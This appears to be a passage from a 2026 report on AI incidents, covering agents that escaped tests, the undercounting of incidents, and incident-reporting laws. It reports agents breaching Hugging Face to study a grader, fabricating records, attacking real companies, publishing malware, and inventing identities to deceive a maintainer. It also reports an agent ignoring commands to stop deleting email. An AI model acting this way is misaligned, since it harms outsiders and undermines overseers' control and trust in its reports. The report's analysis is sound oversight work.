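The agents' actions are fairly well established. METR had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their chains of thought, and estimates that these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents' reasons for acting are inferred from what they wrote.

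METR concludes that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal answers. MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR used AI software to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and that the software labelled 97 as seeking the grader's code or information about it. OpenAI's account gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online. METR's account better explains why agents that already had the right flag kept going.

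Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face and held back. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

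The agents also tried to falsify their own records. At least 20% showed a clear interest in doing so, and METR found fabricated entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments. In every case METR examined, the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automated grader rather than human overseers. METR could not rule out subtler tampering that it missed.

These conclusions about motive are also less reliable because METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. There was far too much text for three people to read. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One failed to make clear that another agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying, but was not confident that it would have caught it.

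The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says it notes any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The agreed scope also excluded some of the most important questions: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also does not know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The attack might have gone further if they had kept running.

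OpenAI has a partial explanation for how the behaviour arose. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. Unauthorised communication also increased, and OpenAI believes this grew out of training that taught models to work in teams. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on trends within one training run, and OpenAI writes only that the rewarded cheating "may have contributed" to the behaviour.

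### Other tests that reached real people and companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. In each incident, Claude had to find a flag on the systems of a fictional organisation. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did. IT Brief New Zealand attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests with Anthropic.

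In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because that company's web domain matched the fictional company's name. Claude broke into the real company's live systems. Irregular normally checks invented names against real ones but missed this little-known domain, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic said this was the only one of the three incidents in which the model continued after apparent evidence that its target was real.

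In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry that developers use to install code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude then obtained and used the company's credentials. At one point Claude had reasoned that the exercise was still a simulation.

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest of these incidents to April. Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July. Two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. There may be more cases. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not fully answered whether it could now confirm that these were the only three.

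The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools while trying to break into a simulated network. Its staff did not expect the agents to use the connection to approach strangers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

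In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

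AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general network monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI now requires a justification for giving agents internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent's actions would be deceptive either way, but more worrying if it knew.

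Such events continued after these disclosures. In October 2026, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI progress, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* attributes three separate events to an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as people intend, that involved a company called Trajectory Labs. The evaluation evidently left the agents able to reach an outside organisation's live website. Epoch AI reports that the agents accessed no private data, so the harm seems to have been slight, but the events came more than two months after AISI had published its warning to other evaluators.

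### Outside security testing

An agent told to hack something might be expected to hack too much, so cases involving other kinds of tasks are important, even though the evidence for them is thinner.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run themselves and connect to their own accounts. According to the AI Incident Database, it reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. Someone noticed the problem while the agent was still working. The failed assumption was that a typed instruction would reliably stop it. An agent has to interpret an instruction, whereas cutting off its access to the mailbox works whatever the agent does. The database has only one report of the incident, and its title uses only the words "tried to delete", so it is unclear how much email Yue lost, if any. The database also doesn't record any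 change to OpenClaw as a result.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces other agents that used a public web security service to get around limits on their internet access while looking up statistics. On three occasions the agents also tried to hack organisations that publish data, and the targets included an Australian government website. Cable and colleagues link at least some of this activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. A follow-up a week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), reports two more attempts, both crude and unsuccessful, against a US Department of Education site and Canada's national library and archive. Cable and colleagues found no instance in their data of agents obtaining non-public information.

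Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, examined public traces of the same activity for 48 hours and were less reassuring. The agents had got into some staging environments, the private copies of websites where owners test changes. Some of the agents' methods also left records erased or inaccessible, so public evidence could not rule out access to sensitive data. Majid and colleagues infer that the agents were assigned to research public health and other data, perhaps as part of a test. If so, nobody had asked them to hack anything.

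Agents thought to be OpenAI's also took over an abandoned German wiki and used it to trade answers on a timed test. They made some of their edits under a name that looked identical to an administrator's. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that there were thousands of these agents, and that volunteers soon found other sites where agents had gathered.

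Models from other developers have done milder versions of the same thing. During benchmark runs, models from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, as well as xAI's Grok 4.5, tried to get past registration requirements and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to Transluce's *Incident Investigations*. The investigators did not establish that any succeeded.

### What recurs

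In nearly all of these cases, a test could affect the real world, but for different reasons. Anthropic did not know that its test machines were online, AISI had put its agents online on purpose, and OpenAI's agents made a connection that OpenAI had tried to prevent. Checking the configuration would have been enough only in Anthropic's case.

The agents could also do more than their tasks required. OpenAI's agents had to install packages, but the shared credentials they received for this also let them leave messages for each other without exploiting any flaw. AISI's agents had to download tools, but could contact anyone on the internet. OpenClaw could evidently delete email as well as read it.

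Impossible or badly specified tasks recur in these incidents. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe the only solution was outside the test. Anthropic's instructions set no limit on where Claude could look for the flag. OpenAI found that the agents behind the breach had used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, and that agents rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible. But some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

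Discovery was often late, and it frequently depended on an outsider or on a search prompted by someone else's incident.

| Case | First known activity | Came to light | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 9 July | By 16 July at Hugging Face, 20 July at OpenAI | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; an alert about a different target led OpenAI to its agents |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April | July | Anthropic searched old test records after OpenAI's disclosure |
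| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | General network monitoring flagged unusual traffic |
| German wiki | 24 May | September | Outside researchers published a report |
| Agents seeking public data | 6 March or earlier | September | Outside researchers examined public web records |

The dates for the wiki show when the public found out. OpenAI seems to have known months earlier, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), an article on the technology site Techdirt.

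These shared conditions do not by themselves show what causes an incident, because they are drawn only from cases where something went wrong. Most runs under similar conditions passed without trouble. In AISI's test, 112 of the 122 runs stayed within the limits, and Anthropic found problems in only six of more than 141,000. OpenAI came closest to an experiment when it later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. A developer's setup can therefore make the same model far more or less dangerous.

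### Engineering failures or early loss of control?

Commentators disagree about whether these events have one underlying cause. Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, argues that they were separate failures of containment, configuration, authorisation and benchmark design, not a single escape repeated at four labs, and that organisations should respond to each accordingly. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler likewise warns that treating the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as the same would lead to the wrong fixes, and notes that none of them happened in ordinary commercial use. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software like a person and so hides the practical issues.

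This view fits Anthropic's incidents well. Claude's instructions said it was offline, so it had some reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise. A correctly configured test would also have prevented the harm.

This explanation fits the OpenAI case less well. OpenAI treated the first compromise of its package service as an engineering problem. It closed the hole and rebuilt the service, but the agents found another way out almost as soon as the tests resumed. At AISI, the agents never broke out of their sandbox. Open internet access explains how one of them could contact a maintainer, but not why, without being instructed to, it invented several people to deceive that maintainer.

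The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the incidents as signs of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. It compares them with a list of warning signs and finds the same pattern at OpenAI and Anthropic, where models kept pursuing a goal after their own reasoning had identified a problem. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, called it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence and suggested that it might be the last. OpenAI also uses the term "warning shot".

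The evidence for loss of control has limits too. No investigator has shown that the agents sought power for its own sake or were working against people in general. As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. They also got in each other's way, and some objected to what others were doing. But people can lose control of a system even when its goal is trivial. For several days in July, OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside another company's systems.

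If the problem is mainly one of engineering, such incidents should become rare once developers fix their test environments. If it lies in how the models pursue goals, agents should keep finding new routes even then, and more capable agents should find more of them. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction somewhat supports the engineering explanation, although even a much lower rate can produce incidents when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

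## How many incidents go unrecorded, and of which kinds?

If Anthropic had not searched its old test records, two of the organisations its models harmed might never have known about it, and those incidents would probably not be in any catalogue today. Nobody knows how many incidents go unrecorded. For a few kinds of harm, a fuller source exists, and comparing the catalogues with it suggests that they can miss almost every incident.

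### Why a count is not a rate

An event has to get through six stages to enter a catalogue, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the catalogue must pick up the report, and the event must fit the catalogue's definition. The losses multiply, so if half of the remaining events were lost at each stage, only one in 64 would enter the catalogue.

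The share of incidents that go unrecorded is unknown, and it depends heavily on the kind of incident. A shocking statement by an American chatbot has a good chance of being recorded if it goes viral, as does a fatal robotaxi crash that a regulator investigates. Journalists favour events that are sudden, new and clearly about AI, and victims who speak English and have the means to complain publicly. They also cover a subject more when it is in fashion.

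The count also depends on who is looking for incidents. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AIID. Because most of them submit only what they happen to read, one deliberate search can change the count noticeably. After Atherton searched local news in Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 came from there. A similar search in another small country might find as many incidents, or very few.

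Delay also distorts the count. *Whose Risks Count?* compared the date harm began with the date a catalogue listed for the incident, wherever both were known. The median gap was 117 days, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 485 days. Editors may take even longer to create a record. A wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 entered the AIID only in the May–July 2026 batch. Counts for the most recent months on any chart are therefore provisional, and a fall at the end may only mean that the editors have not caught up.

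Even with a complete count of incidents, calculating a rate would require a figure for exposure, meaning the amount of use during which an incident could have happened. A hundred harmful answers would be alarming in a thousand chatbot conversations, but much less so in a billion. Companies rarely publish how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes.

### Separating reporting, use and danger

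A catalogue's count combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

Suppose use triples, harm per use halves and the share recorded doubles. The count triples, although the technology has become safer.

SORT, the method proposed in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, is meant to separate these. The analyst first writes an exact question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast each has grown. An official register is the best source for these estimates. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

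The comparison classifies each harm by whether exposure and harm per use are rising or falling. A harm is "escalating" if both are rising and "receding" if both are falling. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, and "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each use is more harmful. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the harm is "unclassifiable".

Self-driving cars are the easiest case, because US companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, NHTSA. Its register has 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, an increase of about 90%, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and SORT classes the harm as mitigating with a probability of 91%.

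The mileage is the weak part of this calculation. The 2025 mileage comes from Waymo's announcements of its own mileage, scaled up using two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only one of these shares would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5. Both are lower than the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds. The conclusion also assumes that companies reported as fully in 2025 as in 2024.

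NHTSA's register also gives a sense of what the news leaves out. For 2025, it has almost three times as many reports about one kind of vehicle in one country as the 362 incidents the AIID recorded for all AI systems worldwide. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because most of the crashes damaged only property, some appear in more than one report, and companies must report a crash that happened while the automated system was driving even if another driver caused it. Even so, a legal duty to report evidently captures many events that journalists would not cover.

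There is no such register for chatbots and self-harm. The SORT question was in how many conversations per year a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AIID had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that these records represented two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two records that summarised a broad problem, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three remained after duplicates and general stories were removed.

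The analysts turned instead to usage data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The analysts applied this share to all the main chatbots and estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in the US in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's published test results to estimate that its models responded badly 60% of the time until July 2025, then 20%, and 8% from October. These rates imply 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase of about two-thirds, although the rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%.

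The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and the analysts assumed the results also applied to Gemini, Character.AI and the rest. The tests also used difficult conversations, in which models may do worse than usual. SORT gives a probability of only 59% that the harm is mitigating, and 10% that it is escalating. A bad response does not necessarily injure anyone, so most of the 4 million conversations would not qualify as AI incidents. But the AIID has only 12 records for the year, so it could have missed a great many that would qualify.

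SORT works less well for deliberate harm, which is a serious limitation because fraud makes up a large share of recent incident records. The analysts could not classify deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Attackers do not disclose that they used AI, and failed attacks usually go unreported. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose by 40%. The fall probably reflects a change in which organisations supplied data.

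SORT also has no way to measure the share of harm that gets recorded. The analyst either uses a source that does not depend on the news or assumes that the share stays constant. Comparisons between years are accurate if the share is constant, but if a catalogue records 5% of incidents one year and 10% the next, an unchanged number of incidents will seem to have doubled. Atherton's search in Kosovo changed the share for one country within three months.

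*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) separates "harm per use" into the probability that a system fails and the probability that a failure leads to harm. Its formula multiplies these by the average severity of the harm to give the expected loss from a decision. More human checking lowers the second probability without making the software more accurate. News reports provide little information about either probability, because a failure that somebody catches in time seldom becomes a story. If two hospitals used equally unreliable software but only one had a careful clinician who caught its errors, only the other hospital would appear in a catalogue of incidents.

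Srivastava and Sah's example shows how hard it is to estimate these probabilities from incidents alone. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah infer a 98% probability of failure from that loss, but a single case chosen because it went wrong cannot show how often such systems fail.

### Harms that rarely reach a catalogue

The least visible harms are slow and spread over many people. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a hypothetical credit-scoring model, used in a country where English is not the main language, that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. Each applicant learns only that the lender has refused them. None of them can afford to investigate, no journalist hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

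Other victims know they were harmed but not that AI was involved. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent caller may never know whether the voice was synthetic. Some victims know what happened but want to keep it private, as with intimate images or conversations about suicide. Governments may also withhold terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons.

A company may be no better able to see the harm. A chatbot on a shop's website can involve a model developer, a cloud provider and the firm that built the website, each with part of the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organisation can see every sign of harm in such a case. Providers may be unable to detect diffuse effects unless the people affected complain. More logging would help, but it would also mean storing more of users' private conversations.

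Some harms become harder to count because they are common. Once fake sexual images are widespread in schools, journalists are unlikely to report each new case. A survey asking pupils whether anyone has made such images of them would then give a much better estimate than any collection of news articles.

### Failures that set off no alarm

Many failures produce no technical warning. Error messages and slow responses show that a system has stopped working, but a system can give a false answer as quickly as a true one, without any error message. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that they could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and nothing in the system checked the chatbot's answer against that policy.

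Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, tried to measure how common "silent" failures are, meaning those that set off no monitoring alert and that people discovered through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' files, academic papers, company reports and the press, and 19 of them (53%) were silent.

| Where the failure lay | Incidents | Silent |
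|---|---|---|
| Safety and legal compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Connection between the model and other software | 10 | 4 |
| Testing and monitoring | 5 | 5 |
| Changes in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |
| Servers and other infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **36** | **19** |

The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for failures of testing and monitoring. In one case, developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 noticed that it had begun to follow instructions differently, and their complaints on forums took about a week to bring the change to light. Most of the silent failures in deployed systems were detectable in principle, but nobody had installed the right monitor.

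The 53% is not a reliable estimate of the silent share of all AI failures. Even if the 36 cases were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 37% to 68%, and this sample was far from random. Most of the cases were severe, and Bajaj alone judged which were silent. A second person checked 20 of the incidents, but only for the type of failure. The five testing and monitoring cases are silent almost by definition. Bajaj also counts the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people, although Horizon was conventional software.

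The sample could be biased in either direction. It leaves out every failure that nobody has discovered, because all 36 failures in it eventually became public. It also leaves out most failures that an alarm caught within minutes, because those seldom end up in court.

Figures from cloud computing depend less on publicity. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. This shows that even companies with extensive monitoring rely on people to report a large minority of their problems. The figure is not an estimate of hidden harm, because "incident" in cloud computing usually means any disruption to a service, including an outage that harms nobody.

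### What companies tell investors

Companies often know about failures that outsiders have not heard of, so their disclosures might reveal some unrecorded incidents. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?*, released in November 2026, compared these filings with the records it had merged from the three catalogues.

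Language models sorted the 9,001 incidents into 24 types of risk, and sorted the passages about AI in 18,229 filings from 328 companies into the same types. A human coder checked 100 incidents and 100 passages and agreed closely with the main model. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. For these, the researchers checked whether any company involved had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next filing.

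In 950 cases (50%), no company involved disclosed the type of risk either before or after the incident. In 845 cases, a company disclosed it both before and after. Companies first disclosed the risk after the incident in 99 cases and stopped disclosing it in seven. They reported the incident itself in 33 cases (1.7%).

The gap was widest for what the researchers call social system harms, meaning damage to the information people share, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. Companies failed to disclose the type of risk in 98% of these 169 incidents, compared with 33% of system failures. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention that kind of harm before or afterwards. They did mention harmful content, the type of risk involved when the Gemini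 chatbot told a student to die that same month. The researchers suggest that companies disclose harms that can cost them money, and that harm to the public seldom gives any one person a legal claim.

A company's size may also affect which incidents it discloses. In December 2018 a machine at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's filings mentioned no harm from AI before or after the accident, perhaps because one accident matters little to investors in such a large company.

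The 50% figure is an average over ten years. The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, except for social system harms, with 96% still undisclosed since 2024. Most of the 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk came after the release of ChatGPT, when many companies added warnings about AI at around the same time. Companies learning from their own incidents had little to do with the improvement, as only 6% of these occasions came within a year of a similar incident at the same company.

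The study credits companies with disclosing a risk even when their warnings are vague. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts, although it would tell an investor very little about any particular incident. In a check of 94 matched incidents, the filing described the right kind of harm in 89, but almost half of those descriptions were similarly general. The 98% figure, however, depends on fine distinctions between types of harm. It fell to 58% when the study used seven broad categories instead of 24, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then also counted as a warning about damage to public information.

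The sample also differs from the catalogues as a whole. It leaves out companies that did not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Malicious use makes up 43% of all recorded incidents but only 8% of those matched to filings, largely because many records of fraud do not identify the company behind the AI tool.

All 1,901 incidents were already in a public catalogue, so these percentages don't measure how many incidents go unrecorded. But the study suggests that SEC filings are a poor place to look for unrecorded incidents, since companies rarely report even those the press has covered.

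### Estimating the missing incidents from overlap

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals they cannot see. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. The method also works with lists of events.

Suppose one catalogue has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 60 are in both. The first catalogue contains 60 of the second one's 300 incidents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is 400 / 0.2 = 2,000. In general:

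estimated total = first list × second list / number on both = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

The two catalogues together contain 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 different incidents, so 1,360 are on neither list.

This calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Catalogues that depend on the news break this assumption, because a famous case tends to enter both and an obscure one tends to enter neither. Suppose there really are 2,000 incidents, of which 400 were widely reported and 1,600 were hardly reported at all:

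| | Widely reported | Hardly reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| In the first catalogue | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| In the second catalogue | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| In both | 120 | 10 | 130 |

The catalogues are the same size as before, but 130 incidents are now in both. The formula gives 400 × 300 / 130, or about 923, which is less than half the true total. By that estimate, only about 350 incidents would be missing, when the real number is 1,430.

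Incidents that never reach the news are a bigger problem. If there were another 8,000 of them, neither catalogue would change and the formula would still give 923. At best, the method estimates how many incidents the catalogues could have found from their sources.

Missed matches instead make the estimate too high. If two catalogues describe the same event so differently that nobody links the entries, the overlap looks too small. Missing half of the 60 shared incidents in the original example would double the estimate to 4,000. This is a real risk for AI incidents because the catalogues disagree about what an incident is and when several events should count as one.

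Better versions of the method allow for sources that copy each other. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) applied one to deaths of migrants at sea. A United Nations project had recorded 1,562 deadly incidents between 2014 and 2025, along with the sources for each. Zens and Sigman sorted the sources into four groups: international organisations, governments, charities and other civil society groups, and the media. Their model divides incidents into hidden classes that differ in how likely each group is to report them, so it can account for journalists repeating government announcements.

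They estimated that between 2,170 and 2,952 deadly incidents had occurred, so the project had recorded 53–72% of them. It had recorded a larger share of the deaths, 62–81%, because incidents that killed more people were more likely to be reported. These ranges depend on the model's assumptions. Also, a single team had gathered all the reports and may not have noted every source for every incident.

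A similar estimate for AI would be harder to make. A fatal shipwreck is much easier to identify than a biased algorithm, and the AI catalogues draw mostly on one kind of source, news reports. The AIID also contains some court filings and academic articles, which researchers could treat as separate lists. Complaints to regulators, insurance claims and companies' internal logs would be more useful, because they do not depend on news coverage. No statistical model can estimate the number of incidents of a kind that has no chance of appearing in any of the sources.

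Neither of the main analyses of the AI incident catalogues gives a credible estimate of the total number of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* matched incidents across three catalogues but did not estimate how many all three had missed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* uses catalogue counts only as a minimum, and bases its larger estimates, each covering a single harm, on crash reports and usage data.

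## Do reporting rules catch near misses and early warnings?

The US register of self-driving crashes is much fuller than news coverage because companies are legally required to report. Such duties are new for developers of general-purpose AI. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the EU had them in July 2025. California passed a reporting law that September, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The European and American laws mostly apply only after someone has suffered serious harm, so they don't cover most near misses. US federal guidance published in October 2026 covers near misses, but it is voluntary.

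### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties, and both depend on its definition of a "serious incident". As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
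- serious harm to property or the environment

All four are results that have already happened, so near misses do not count.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened within 15 days of becoming aware of it. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for software developers, gives shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for the most severe or widespread cases. The first report may be incomplete. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

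Article 73 may not apply to much yet, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes what took effect on 2 August 2026 and does not mention those rules.

The other duty, in Article 55, covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and others does. It allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Office has had the power to enforce Article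 55 since 2 August 2026. It has also opened complaint and whistleblower tools, so it doesn't have to rely only on what developers report.

### What California and New York require

California's law, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
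2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

An analysis for the California State Assembly puts the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the law also counts serious injuries toward the 50. Only the law's provision on deception can apply before anyone is hurt.

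Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Law firms differ on which developers must report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) applies the duty to large frontier developers, while ZwillGen and the Assembly analysis apply it to all frontier developers. The wording of the law supports the broader reading, although the state can fine only large developers.

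*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could contain early warnings, but not of dangers that the company has not recognised and therefore has not assessed.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York and Illinois define an incident in essentially the same way as California, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It would have covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and some near misses would have met that test. Later amendments brought the Act into line with California's. *Incident Reporting Beyond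 Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that a new state office called DIGIT will monitor incidents and enforce the Act.

### The federal process

Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires developers to report when their agents break out of a test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the steps the White House began taking in October 2026 to set up a reporting process. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a procedure for these disclosures. The next day, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents.

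NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) has much broader definitions than the state laws. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. It can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. An agent that leaves its sandbox and touches nothing outside has therefore probably caused an incident. In aviation, a similarly harmless event would be closer to a near miss.

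The agencies do not treat an agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident if an attacker directed those actions, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. Investigators may need the agent's full records to tell whether it was hijacked or misbehaved on its own.

Rulemaking is unfinished. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but no statute yet backs the warning. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists sharing incident information as future work. Three bills before Congress would create a federal regulator for advanced AI without overriding stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with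 a suitable federal reporting standard in place of a report to the state.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied private data.

| Rules | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Was the breach reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for the worst cases | Probably not yet applicable | No, the agents were not a high-risk system |
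| EU, general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since August | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it |
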